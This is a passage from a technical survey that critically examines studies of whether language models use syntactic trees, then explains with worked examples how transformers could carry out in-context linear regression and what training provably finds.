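The size of the effect is unclear. Eisape and colleagues report that the largest one, at layer 2 of the smallest GPT-2, made the matching continuation more likely by "~8 fold (3 nats)", but these two figures disagree. Lowering surprisal, the negative logarithm of a probability, by $s$ nats multiplies the probability by $e^s$. Three nats is therefore a factor of about 20, while a factor of 8 is about 2.1 nats, or exactly 3 bits. Perhaps the unit should have been bits, but the paper doesn't settle it. With either factor, the change could be small in absolute terms,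 as Eisape and colleagues say the effects are. For example, a continuation with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would still be below 1 in 1,000 after an eightfold increase.

The edits may also have changed something simpler than the parse. Eisape and colleagues show that GPT-2 gives "went on" a higher probability after "Even though the band performed the party" than after "Even though the band left the party", because "performed" is much less likely than "left" to take "the party" as its object. An edit that made GPT-2's representation of "left" more like that of "performed" would have the same effect even if GPT-2 kept no stack or partial tree, and an edit as early as layer 2 might well do that. The edits' effects on continuations that fit both parses, or neither, could have helped rule this out, but they were hard to interpret. The evidence that GPT-2 uses a parse is therefore weaker than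 the evidence that BERT does.

### Units that respond to agreement

Another approach starts with a model's grammatical behaviour and looks for the parts of the model that support it. Much of this work uses BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which contains 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs. Each set tests one rule. A pair for subject-verb agreement could be "The keys are big" and "The keys is big". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so the test doesn't require asking it about grammar.

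Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, ran BLiMP sentences through seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. A unit is one number in the hidden state at one layer. For each grammatical rule, they recorded every unit's size at the last token of the sentence and picked the 1% of units that differed most reliably between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers with 2,560 units each, that is 870 units.

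These units were consistent across different sentences testing the same rule. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated the search on each half of a rule's sentences, the two sets shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the rule. When they labelled grammatical sentences at random as "grammatical" or "ungrammatical", the overlap was only about 1%.

They tested the units' causal importance by ablation. They used half of a rule's sentence pairs to identify the units, set those units to zero, and measured accuracy on the other half. Accuracy fell by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 points when they zeroed the same number of random units. The drop varied widely between models. It was 20.9 points for Gemma and 12.7 for Mistral, but only 0.8 for DeepSeek, which is less than the average for random units.

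The units for different kinds of agreement overlapped. The tests covered subject-verb agreement, agreement between a determiner and its noun ("these keys"), and agreement between a pronoun and what it refers to ("Mary saw herself"). On average, two kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their units, while agreement and other rules shared only 6% to 8%. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found a similar pattern in Russian and, less uniformly, in Chinese. Across 57 languages, pairs of languages with more similar syntax shared more units for subject-verb agreement.

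They interpret this as evidence that agreement is a real category inside the models. But in another control, they replaced a noun or verb with another of similar length and frequency, which made the sentence odd in meaning but still grammatical. The units that responded to this change overlapped 13% with the agreement units. That is only slightly below the overlap between different kinds of agreement, and well above the overlap between agreement and other grammatical rules. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to a word that doesn't fit, rather than to agreement itself.

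Even if the shared units are specific to agreement, they needn't involve a tree. Matching the adjacent words in "these keys", for example, takes no parsing. Parsing matters for finding which noun a distant verb should agree with, but units that check for a match could work the same way whether the model found that noun from a tree or from a rough rule about nearby words. The ablation also removed all the units for a grammatical rule at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the shared ones. Kryvosheieva and colleagues say that testing the shared units' importance will require further interventions.

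### Probe scores and grammatical accuracy in 32 models

If models rely on the tree that probes find, we might expect models with more accurate trees to be better at grammar. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* tests this with 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters, including versions of GPT-2, Llama, RoBERTa and T5. For each model, it takes the layer where the probe scored best on Penn Treebank sentences and measures how much of the tree the probe recovers from BLiMP's grammatical sentences. It then compares that score with the model's accuracy on the minimal pairs.

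The study fits a linear regression across models, $y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x$, where $y$ is the model's accuracy and $x$ is the probe's score. It uses the structural probe, an orthogonal version that rotates the hidden states and then rescales each dimension, and a head-word probe that predicts which word each word depends on. "Filler-gap" sentences are ones like "What did she eat?", where "what" is the object of a verb some distance away.

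| Probe | Sentence pairs | Slope $\beta_1$ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | All of BLiMP | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal | All of BLiMP | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word | All of BLiMP | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Structural | Pronoun agreement | 0.165 | 0.019 | 0.268 |
| Structural | Subject-verb agreement | −0.108 | 1.0 | 0.007 |
| Structural | Filler-gap | −0.028 | 1.0 | −0.033 |

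Adjusted R² is the share of the variation between models that the probe score accounts for, with a correction for chance. For the structural probe on all of BLiMP, it is about 5%, and the p-value of 0.117 means that a slope at least this far from zero would come up about 12% of the time if there were no relationship. The slope for subject-verb agreement is slightly negative, which is more surprising because a tree should help a model find the subject.

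Pronoun agreement is the one exception, and the study gives a good reason not to trust it. Models with better hidden states in general might do well on both probes and grammar, so the researchers also trained a non-syntactic control probe. It predicts how far apart two words with the same part of speech are in GloVe, an older set of word vectors that ignore context. This probe's scores significantly predicted accuracy on a grammar test of irregular forms, such as "broke" and "broken". With this many comparisons, a probe's scores can predict accuracy on a test even if what the probe measures doesn't explain that accuracy.

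With only 32 models, though, the study could easily miss a modest relationship. The first row of the table implies a 95% confidence interval for the slope of roughly −0.04 to 0.30. An extra 10 points of tree recovery could therefore come with anything from slightly lower accuracy to accuracy about 3 points higher. The models also include several sizes from the same families, so they provide less independent evidence than 32 unrelated models would.

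A minimal pair may depend on only one of a sentence's many links. The study therefore looks at the critical link, such as the one between subject and verb, in four of BLiMP's hardest sets. For most models, in three of the four sets, the probe's search for the link and the model's judgment of the pair both succeeded or both failed only 40% to 60% of the time.

This match rate is close to what coin tosses would give, but it also depends on how often the probe and the model each succeed. Suppose the probe finds the link in 90% of sentences and the model gets 50% of the pairs right. The two can then match only 40% to 60% of the time, however closely they are related. A match rate in this range therefore can't by itself show that the link is irrelevant to the model's choice.

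*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* also compares, within each model, the probe's average UUAS on pairs the model got right with its average on pairs the model got wrong. This avoids the problem above. The average for the correct pairs was significantly higher in at least five models on only 8 of the 67 sets. The models make few mistakes on easy sets, which leaves little to compare, but that is unlikely to explain all of the other 59 sets. I think this is the most serious evidence against relying on probe scores, because it compares different sentences within the same model.

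### "John promised Mary to leave"

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, also compare what a probe can read with what a model does, but on the same items. They use control verbs, which determine who does the action of a second verb:

- John told Mary to leave. (Mary leaves.)
- John promised Mary to leave. (John leaves.)

Linguists call the first object control and the second subject control. Choosing the nearest noun works for "told" but not for "promised". An unlabelled dependency tree won't help, because it has the same shape for both sentences. The study therefore concerns syntactic information other than the tree that Hewitt and Manning's probe recovers.

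The researchers wrote 48 items, 16 each in English, Chinese and German, half with each type of control. A model answered a question ("Who is understood to leave early?") or chose between two paraphrases, and they compared the probabilities it gave the two answers. They also trained linear probes to identify the right noun from the hidden states. The largest of their seven main models, Qwen3-14B Instruct, gave these results:

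| Measure | Object control | Subject control |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Answering a question | 0.833 | 0.792 |
| Choosing a paraphrase | 0.958 | 0.583 |
| Choosing an answer, averaged over both orders | 0.896 | 0.938 |
| Choosing a label, averaged over both orders | 0.917 | 0.958 |

Lu and colleagues emphasise the third row, where the probe identifies the right noun every time but the model chooses the right paraphrase for only 58% of the subject-control items. They conclude that the model encodes who leaves but falls back on the nearest noun when it answers.

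The last two rows make that hard to accept for this model. When Lu and colleagues presented the options in both orders and averaged the results, Qwen3-14B Instruct got 94% to 96% of the subject-control items right. So most of the apparent failure may come from the way the paraphrase question lists its options. They say they have ruled out option order, but they cite figures from the 0.6-billion-parameter model, which stayed at 50% to 56% overall. The 14B model got only 50% on subject control under a third scoring method, without the averaging, so its score depends heavily on how it is tested.

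The sample is also very small. A score of 0.583 is 14 out of 24, with a 95% interval of about 39% to 76%. The probe's perfect score is the best result from 200 probes (40 layers times five ways of combining hidden states), so it overstates how well a typical probe performs.

A probe could also succeed by memorising verbs, because all eight German subject-control items use the same one, *versprach* ("promised"). When the researchers tested the 14B probe on verbs missing from its training, its subject-control accuracy fell from 1.000 to 0.889. That is still well above chance, so this model does seem to encode something general about the two kinds of verb. Subject-control accuracy fell much further in the six smaller models, which undermines the study's largest reported gap, between a probe accuracy of 0.903 and a behavioural accuracy of 0.250 in Qwen3-0.6B Instruct.

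The interventions are more informative than the gaps. In Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, even large pushes to the hidden states along the probe's direction didn't change any of the answers tested. But replacing the hidden states at layer 26 with states from a suitable sentence corrected wrong answers to subject-control questions 37 percentage points more often than states from an unsuitable one did. The probe worked best about ten layers earlier. The model apparently does use information about who leaves, but in a form or at a layer that the probe's direction doesn't capture. Qwen3-14B Instruct showed the same delay, while two models without instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions) showed little or none. These are too few models and sentences to conclude that instruction tuning causes the delay.

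### Giving a model the parse

*Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* reports that its method for adding sentence structure to Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B made their trees easier for probes to recover and also improved their accuracy on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark. Accuracy rose from 78.58% to 83.12% for Qwen and from 79.95% to 84.61% for Llama.

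The method first runs a separate parser on the text, then averages the input vectors of the words in each phrase to make one vector per phrase. A new attention component lets each token attend to the phrases that are already complete, and a learned gate controls how much this changes the token's hidden state. Lower layers attend to small phrases and higher layers to larger ones. Training adjusts only the parts added to the models, and it uses multiple-choice questions instead of grammatical judgements.

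The gain of more than 4 points from supplying a parse suggests that the original models either encoded an incomplete parse or didn't fully use the one they had. The gain doesn't show which, and some of it could come from the extra training and parameters. The paper reports that supplying the parse worked better than continued training without it. Giving the same component scrambled trees would be an even more direct comparison, because only the correctness of the parse would differ.

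Probe scores and BLiMP accuracy rise together in this experiment, unlike in the comparison of 32 models. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the parser supplied the structure here and a probe could be detecting what the parser added. The experiment shows that a model can learn to use a tree supplied from outside, but the original model may still make little use of its own.

### Use within a model and differences between models

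The results from editing BERT and from comparing the 32 models can both be right. Editing the tree inside one model shows how that model's predictions change as a result, while a regression across models shows whether those with better trees also make better predictions, which depends on all the other differences between the models.

Suppose two models choose the right verb whenever their tree is right, and otherwise use a rough rule about nearby words. Model A has the right tree for 80% of sentences, and its rough rule works half the time, so its accuracy is 80% + 20% × 0.5 = 90%. Model B has the right tree for only 70%, but its rough rule works 80% of the time, so its accuracy is 70% + 30% × 0.8 = 94%. B is better at choosing verbs despite having the worse tree. Both models still use their trees, since destroying them would reduce A's accuracy to 50% and B's to 80%.

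This doesn't explain why probe scores fail to separate a single model's successes from its failures. In the example, each model does better on sentences where its tree is right, so a probe that measured the tree accurately should score higher on the pairs the model gets right. The two findings can both hold only if the probe measures something other than the tree the model uses, or if the model uses the tree too little for the difference to show in the scores.

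There is some evidence for both. Probes attach the wrong noun to a verb even in short sentences, and the model may not make the same mistake. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* also reads each tree from the layer where the probe scores best, but in the relative-clause experiment, BERT used the clause boundary only in certain layers. Models may also use the tree only slightly, since the effects in BERT and GPT-2 were modest even when researchers strengthened the signal or chose the probe that steered best. An influence that small could exist in every model and still make almost no difference to which sentences the model gets right.

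## How could a transformer fit a linear model while reading a prompt?

A transformer's weights stay fixed while it reads a prompt, so it must use the ordinary operations of its layers to fit a linear model to the examples. Several researchers have worked out weights that make those operations perform linear regression. Most of their proofs show only that such weights exist, but for a few simplified models there are also proofs about which weights training produces.

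### Two examples and a query

Take a prompt with two examples and a query:

- $x_1 = (1, 0)$, with output $y_1 = 2$
- $x_2 = (1, 1)$, with output $y_2 = 1$
- $x_{\text{query}} = (0, 1)$, with its output to be predicted

If we stack the inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the outputs in a vector $Y$, one formula covers both least squares ($\lambda = 0$) and ridge regression ($\lambda > 0$):

$$w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y, \qquad X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

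The moment vector $X^\top Y$ is easy to compute because it is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its output: $2 \times (1,0) + 1 \times (1,1) = (3,1)$. The hard part is computing the matrix inverse. Least squares gives $w = (2, -1)$, which fits both examples exactly and predicts −1 for the query. Ridge regression with $\lambda = 1$ gives $w = (1, 0)$ and predicts 0.

Gradient descent avoids the inverse. If the loss is half the total squared error, a step of size $\eta$ changes the weights to

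$$w + \eta \sum_i (y_i - w \cdot x_i)\, x_i$$

The first step from $w = 0$ gives $w = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$, which is $\eta$ times the moment vector, or $(3\eta, \eta)$. The prediction for the query is then $\eta$, which has the wrong sign for any positive step size.

### One step is one attention head

That first prediction can also be written as

$$\Big(\eta \sum_i y_i x_i\Big) \cdot x_{\text{query}} = \eta \sum_i y_i\, (x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}})$$

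The right-hand side has the form of linear attention, which leaves out the softmax and multiplies each value vector by its matching score, so a head's output is $\sum_i (q \cdot k_i)\, v_i$. If the query is $x_{\text{query}}$, the keys are the $x_i$ and the values are the $\eta y_i$, this output is exactly the prediction after one step of gradient descent. This is the core of a construction in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022).

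In the example, the dot products with the query are 0 and 1, so the head outputs $\eta(2 \times 0 + 1 \times 1) = \eta$. The sign is wrong because only $x_2$ overlaps with the query, and its output is positive. To find that the second weight is negative, we have to compare the examples with each other and see that the output drops from 2 to 1 between $x_1$ and $x_2$, but a single head of this kind compares each example only with the query.

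The head takes the dot products first and adds up the results, so it also never computes the weight vector $w$. A transformer could therefore make the same predictions as a fitted linear model without storing $w$ in any hidden state.

The construction assumes that each example arrives as one token containing both $x$ and $y$, with a 0 in place of the query's unknown output. An explanation on ICLR Blogposts (2024) gives explicit matrices. For a start from $w = 0$ and inputs of two numbers, they are

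$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

followed by multiplication by the step size. The key and query matrices keep $x$ and drop $y$, while the value matrix keeps only $y$, with its sign reversed.

### More layers, more steps

Because of that minus sign, the layer subtracts the new prediction from the $y$ of every token. Each example's token then holds the part of its output that the linear model doesn't yet explain. As von Oswald and colleagues point out, changing the outputs in this way has the same effect on the loss as changing the weights. The next layer can therefore take the next gradient step by repeating the same operation on what is left. With $\eta = 0.5$, the example develops like this:

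| Layers | Left to explain at $x_1$ | Left to explain at $x_2$ | Prediction for the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.375 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 0.4375 | −0.25 | −0.3125 |
| 10 | 0.12 | −0.07 | −0.81 |
| 20 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.98 |

The query's token holds the negative of the prediction, so the model has to flip the sign at the end. The construction also excludes the query from the keys and values. Otherwise, from the second layer on, the model would treat its own prediction as another example.

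The sign is right from the third layer, but the value takes many more layers to get close to −1. The loss curves almost seven times as strongly in one direction as in another. Step sizes above about 0.76 overshoot in the more curved direction and diverge, while smaller steps make slow progress in the other.

Preconditioning fixes this by multiplying each gradient by a matrix $A$ that evens out the two directions. With $A = (X^\top X)^{-1}$, a single step from zero gives $(2, -1)$, the least-squares answer. But the right $A$ depends on the prompt, and a layer's matrices are the same for every prompt, so a fixed $A$ can only suit prompts typical in training.

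Layers can also adapt to the prompt by changing the inputs. If a head uses the $x_i$ as its values, it can replace every input, including the query, with

$$x - \gamma \sum_i x_i\, (x_i \cdot x)$$

In the example, setting $\gamma = 0.2$ reduces the ratio between the steepest and shallowest directions from 6.9 to 1.8, so later gradient steps converge much faster. Von Oswald and colleagues call this kind of change a curvature correction, and the resulting algorithm is called GD++.

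### Regression from four operations

Linear attention is a simplification, since standard transformers use softmax. Akyürek and colleagues designed their constructions for a decoder with softmax attention, feed-forward networks and layer normalisation, in which each $x$ and each $y$ is a separate token. They treat the hidden state as storage space and define four operations on it:

- `mov` copies numbers from one position to a later one.
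- `aff` multiplies stored numbers by fixed matrices and adds a constant.
- `mul` multiplies two matrices stored at the same position.
- `div` divides stored numbers by the absolute value of another stored number.

Each operation takes one layer. For `mov`, information about position makes one attention score so large that the softmax puts practically all its weight on the position to copy from. Multiplication is harder, because nothing in a feed-forward network directly multiplies two stored numbers. Akyürek and colleagues get an approximate product from GeLU, a smooth function that the network applies to each number separately:

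$$ab \approx \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\,\big(\mathrm{GeLU}(a+b) - \mathrm{GeLU}(a) - \mathrm{GeLU}(b)\big)$$

This is accurate only for small numbers. It gives 0.0099 for $0.1 \times 0.1$ but 0.34 for $1 \times 1$, so the construction scales the numbers down before multiplying and scales the result back up.

Theorem 1 of "What learning algorithm is in-context learning?" states that a transformer can take one gradient step on one example and apply the updated weights to the query. This requires a constant number of layers and a hidden state whose size grows in proportion to $d$, the number of values in each input. The proof copies $x_1$ to the position of $y_1$, computes the error $w \cdot x_1 - y_1$, multiplies it by $x_1$, updates $w$, and copies the result to the query's position for a final dot product. This takes nine operations, including one for an optional ridge penalty, and therefore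 nine layers. Unlike the linear attention construction, which needs only one layer and uses all the examples at once, this one writes the weight vector into the hidden states, where a probe could find it.

Further groups of layers can handle the remaining examples. In the running problem, with no penalty and a learning rate that moves the weights by half the error times the input, $x_1$ changes the weights from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$. These weights correctly predict 1 for $x_2$, so the second step changes nothing. The prediction for the query is 0. A single pass over the examples doesn't reach the least-squares answer either.

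Theorem 2 concerns an exact method. The Sherman–Morrison formula updates the inverse of a matrix when one example is added, without inverting the matrix again. If $M$ is the current inverse, a new input $x$ changes it to

$$M - \frac{(Mx)(Mx)^\top}{1 + x^\top M x}$$

For ridge regression with $\lambda = 1$, $M$ starts as the identity matrix, and the two examples change it as follows:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & -0.2 \\ -0.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

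Multiplying the last matrix by the moment vector $(3,1)$ gives $(1,0)$, the exact ridge solution. The penalty $\lambda$ can't be 0, because $M$ starts as the identity divided by $\lambda$, but a small penalty gives nearly the least-squares solution. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the prediction for the query is −0.96.

The theorem covers one update, which again takes a constant number of layers, but the hidden state must hold whole matrices and so grows with $d^2$. For inputs of 20 numbers, the quantities in the proof for this exact method take up about 1,300 numbers per position, compared with about 80 for gradient descent. Both methods need more layers for every example they process in turn.

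### What training provably finds

The clearest results on which weights training finds come from single layers of linear attention, which are simple enough to analyse completely. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, considered prompts of $n$ examples whose inputs and hidden weights follow normal distributions. They proved that the lowest possible average loss is reached by a layer that predicts

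$$\hat y = x_{\text{query}}^\top A \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i\Big), \qquad A = \Big(\frac{n+1}{n}\Lambda + \frac{\operatorname{tr}\Lambda}{n} I\Big)^{-1}$$

This is one step of preconditioned gradient descent. The covariance matrix $\Lambda$ measures how much the input numbers vary and how they vary together, and $\operatorname{tr}\Lambda$ is their total variance. $A$ approaches $\Lambda^{-1}$ as the number of examples grows. When there are few examples, the last term shrinks the weights, much as a ridge penalty does.

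If the training inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, $A$ is just the number 0.4 for prompts with two examples. The weights in the running problem are then $(0.6, 0.2)$ and the prediction is 0.2. So even the best possible layer gets the sign wrong on this prompt, because it is best only on average. Suppose instead that the training inputs have the same correlation as the two examples:

$$\Lambda = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

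The best layer then gives the weights $(2/3, 0)$ and predicts 0. This prediction is closer to −1, but only because the training distribution matches the prompt.

*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) proves that training reaches this optimum. Ahn and colleagues' result doesn't imply this, because the loss isn't convex and gradient descent could in principle get stuck elsewhere. The proof assumes an unlimited supply of prompts, infinitely small training steps and a particular kind of random starting point. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) also studies one layer of linear attention but, according to Ahn and colleagues, uses a different distribution of data.

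The matrix $A$ in the formula depends on the length of the training prompts and doesn't adjust to the length of a new prompt, which limits the layer's accuracy. Suppose each input has 20 uncorrelated numbers and each training prompt has 40 examples. As a new prompt gets longer, the layer's predictions approach only $40/(40 + 20 + 1)$, or about 66%, of the correct values. Least squares would recover the rule exactly from 20 examples, because the examples have no noise.

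Changing the inputs causes a bigger problem. If a layer was trained on long prompts and every input in a new long prompt is twice as large, $\sum_i y_i x_i$ becomes four times as large while $A$ stays the same, so the predictions are four times too large. Least squares adjusts because it computes the inverse from the prompt's own inputs. Zhang and colleagues proved that one layer of linear attention remains vulnerable to such shifts even after training on prompts with varied input distributions, though it does tolerate noisy outputs and, given enough examples, unusual queries. The layer has learned a good shortcut for a particular distribution of inputs rather than a general method for linear regression.

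Deeper models are harder to analyse. Ahn and colleagues proved that $L$ layers of linear attention can take $L$ steps of preconditioned gradient descent if most entries of their matrices are zero. For two layers with this restriction, symmetric matrices and uncorrelated inputs, one of the best solutions is gradient descent with a separate step size for each coordinate. For more layers, they found only critical points, where the training loss has zero slope. Some of these carry out preconditioned gradient descent, and with fewer restrictions on the matrices, one carries out a version of GD++. But a critical point need not be a minimum, so these theorems don't establish where training ends up.

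### Dividing by the variance

The two-example problem amounts to fitting a straight line. The first number in both example inputs is 1, so its weight is the line's intercept. The second number is $x$, and the examples give the points $0 \to 2$ and $1 \to 1$, which lie on the line $2 - x$. The first number in the query $(0,1)$ is 0, which removes the intercept, so the answer is the slope, −1.

For a line, least squares has a simple formula. At a new point $u$, it predicts

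$$\hat y = \bar y + \frac{C}{V}(u - \bar x)$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages, $V$ is the variance of the inputs and $C$ is their covariance with the outputs. Here $\bar x = 0.5$, $\bar y = 1.5$, $V = 0.25$ and $C = -0.25$, so the slope is −1 and the prediction at $u = 2$ is 0.

*In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026) showed that a transformer with linear attention can approximate this formula with two layers, two heads per layer and hidden states of four numbers. The first layer subtracts the averages. The second computes $C$ and $V$, and layer normalisation then divides one by the other, as Akyürek and colleagues had done earlier for their `div` operation.

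Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a hidden state's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose a hidden state holds these four numbers:

$$(0.25,\; -0.00025,\; 0.00025,\; -0.25)$$

The large entries are $V$ and $-V$, and the small ones are $C/1000$ and $-C/1000$. Their average is 0, and their standard deviation is about $V/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.177, almost all of it from the large entries. Normalising divides $C/1000$ by this standard deviation, which gives about −0.00141. Multiplying by $1000/\sqrt{2}$, which is the same for every prompt, then gives the slope $C/V$, which is −1 here.

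This first construction needs a long prompt because it mixes the query in with the examples. With two examples and $u = 2$, the first layer would calculate the average input as 1.5 instead of 0.5. A follow-up, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (Hagiwara, 2026), fixes this by masking the query when the layers compute averages and products.

Hagiwara also reports that training can lead to the exact formula. But that training used the least-squares predictions themselves as targets and added a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, so we can't infer from it what a transformer learns from ordinary regression prompts. The division also requires some weights to be extremely large and others close to zero. It works only for a single input variable, because with several variables the division by $V$ becomes a matrix inverse.

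### What changes with softmax

The proofs for linear attention don't carry over directly to standard attention. In the running example, the scores are 0 and 1. A softmax turns them into weights of 0.27 and 0.73, and a head with the outputs as its values gives $0.27 \times 2 + 0.73 \times 1 = 1.27$. Softmax weights are positive and add up to one, so this head's output is between 1 and 2 whatever the scores are. It can't produce the least-squares prediction of −1 without further processing.

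Replacing the softmax with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero, brings attention closer to the linear case. But according to *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (Zhang and Cao, 2026), an existing construction for classification with ReLU attention needs a number of heads that grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error. Reducing the error by a factor of ten therefore requires about a hundred times as many heads.

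Zhang and Cao found a classification problem for which softmax is exactly right. Each output is now +1 or −1, and the linear model $\theta$ should give a positive score to inputs in one class and a negative score to the others. Write $z_i = y_i x_i$, so that $\theta \cdot z_i$ is positive when example $i$ is on the correct side. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{-\theta \cdot z_i}$$

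Dividing the negative gradient by the loss gives

$$-\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{L(\theta)} = \sum_i \frac{e^{-\theta \cdot z_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\theta \cdot z_j}}\, z_i$$

The fraction is a softmax, so an attention head with $-\theta$ as its query and the $z_i$ as both keys and values computes the direction exactly. Adding this direction to $\theta$ is one step of normalised gradient descent, and each layer can perform one step with a single head.

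If the two earlier inputs, $x_1 = (1,0)$ and $x_2 = (1,1)$, have labels +1 and −1, then $z_1 = (1,0)$ and $z_2 = (-1,-1)$. Starting from $\theta = (0,0)$, both examples get a weight of one half, and a step of size 1 gives $\theta = (0, -0.5)$. This puts $x_2$ on the correct side but leaves $x_1$ with a score of 0. In the next layer, the softmax gives $x_1$ more weight, 0.62 to 0.38, and the step gives $\theta = (0.24, -0.88)$, which classifies both correctly. With more layers, $\theta$ approaches the direction with the widest margin between the boundary and the nearest examples.

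The exact match depends on the loss. Zhang and Cao call the problem logistic regression, following a convention in the theoretical literature, but they use the exponential loss above instead of the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-\theta \cdot z_i})$. The input also has a special form: each example is already multiplied by its label, and the current $\theta$ has a separate slot.

They also analysed mathematically what happens when one such layer is trained to copy a single step of ordinary gradient descent. They proved that training leads to normalised gradient descent instead, and suggest that transformers may discover algorithms different from the one they are trained to copy. In their proof, however, training has little opportunity to reach any other algorithm. The layer's entries all start at zero, symmetry keeps nearly all of them there, and training adjusts only two numbers. One sets how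 much weight the softmax gives to poorly classified examples, and the other sets how far the layer moves $\theta$. Every positive choice of these numbers gives normalised gradient descent at some step size, possibly on rescaled inputs.

Ordinary transformers have far more freedom, so a proof that particular weights would work is little evidence of which weights training will produce. The transformer that Akyürek and colleagues trained on prompts of 40 examples has 16 layers, too few for their gradient descent construction described above. That construction uses nine layers per example, so a single pass over the prompt would take 360. If the trained model uses gradient descent, it must do so in fewer layers.

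## What do transformers trained on regression prompts actually compute?

Proofs about which network weights training produces cover only simplified attention, so the evidence for ordinary transformers comes from experiments. Garg and colleagues trained a GPT-2-style transformer with 12 layers, 8 heads and 9.5 million parameters to predict each output in a prompt from its input and the earlier input-output pairs. Each input was a list of 20 numbers, and a linear rule specific to the prompt determined the outputs, with no noise added. The inputs and the rule's weights were drawn from normal distributions. Training took 500,000 steps and used 32 million different weight vectors for the rules.

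Error here is squared error, scaled so that always answering 0 scores 1. With 20 examples, least squares recovers the rule exactly and scores 0, while the transformer scored 0.02. With 40 examples, the transformer scored 0.0006. With fewer than 20, too few to determine the rule, its error was close to that of least squares. Two simpler methods did far worse. One averaged the outputs of the nearest examples. The other averaged the products $y_i x_i$ and took the dot product with the query, which amounts to a single gradient step.

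The transformer can't have achieved these scores by memorising the weight vectors it saw in training. Garg and colleagues calculated that the best of those 32 million vectors would give an error of about 0.2 on a new prompt, hundreds of times the transformer's error.

They then changed the prompts in ways that the model had not met in training:

| Change to the prompt | Error with 40 examples |
|---|---|
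| None | 0.0006 |
| All inputs lie in a random 10-dimensional subspace | 0.00057 |
| Examples share one pattern of signs, the query has another | 0.004 |
| Rule's weights doubled | 0.0016 |
| Rule's weights tripled | 0.0278 |
| Inputs doubled | 0.043 |
| Inputs tripled | 0.58 |
| Inputs divided by three | 0.30 |

Prompts with inputs from a 10-dimensional subspace are a good test of the method, because after 10 examples every new input is a combination of earlier ones. The transformer handled these prompts, even though in its 20-dimensional training prompts this happens only after 20 examples. Changes of scale did more damage. Exact least squares would have an error of 0 in every row, so the transformer doesn't carry out least squares in full generality. But it adapts to the prompt better than one layer of linear attention could. If training had tuned such a layer to 40 examples at the original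 scale, doubling the inputs would make it overshoot by a factor of about 2.6, giving an error of at least 2.6, compared with 0.043 for the transformer.

When the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others, the model matched least squares for only the first 10 examples, after which its error stopped improving.

### Which kind of regression?

Akyürek and colleagues compared a transformer's predictions with those of several textbook methods on the same prompts. Each input had 8 numbers, and the best of the many model sizes they tried had 16 layers. They also compared implied weights, which they got by fixing the examples, running the model on many queries, and fitting a linear function to its predictions. These weights describe the model's behaviour and don't depend on finding a weight vector in its hidden states.

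On noise-free prompts, the squared difference between the transformer's predictions and those of least squares was below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. One step of gradient descent, a single pass over the examples one at a time, ridge regression and nearest neighbours all matched the transformer less well.

The agreement extended to prompts with fewer than 8 examples, where many weight vectors fit perfectly. If the only example is $(1,0) \to 2$, for instance, the weights $(2,0)$ and $(2,5)$ both fit. By convention, least squares takes the shortest such vector, here $(2,0)$, and the transformer's predictions were consistent with that choice. This is probably because the training weights came from a normal distribution centred on zero, which makes the shortest vector the best guess.

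With noisy outputs, the best guess changes. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and the weights have variance $\tau^2$, probability theory gives the prediction with the lowest expected squared error. It is ridge regression with the penalty

$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

If the noise has the same variance as the weights, the optimal ridge penalty is $\lambda = 1$, and ridge regression on the examples $1 \to 2.1$ and $2 \to 3.9$ gives a weight of 1.65. If the noise has a quarter of that variance, the optimal penalty is $\lambda = 0.25$ and the weight is 1.89. At every noise level that Akyürek and colleagues tried, the transformer matched ridge regression best when the penalty was the optimal one.

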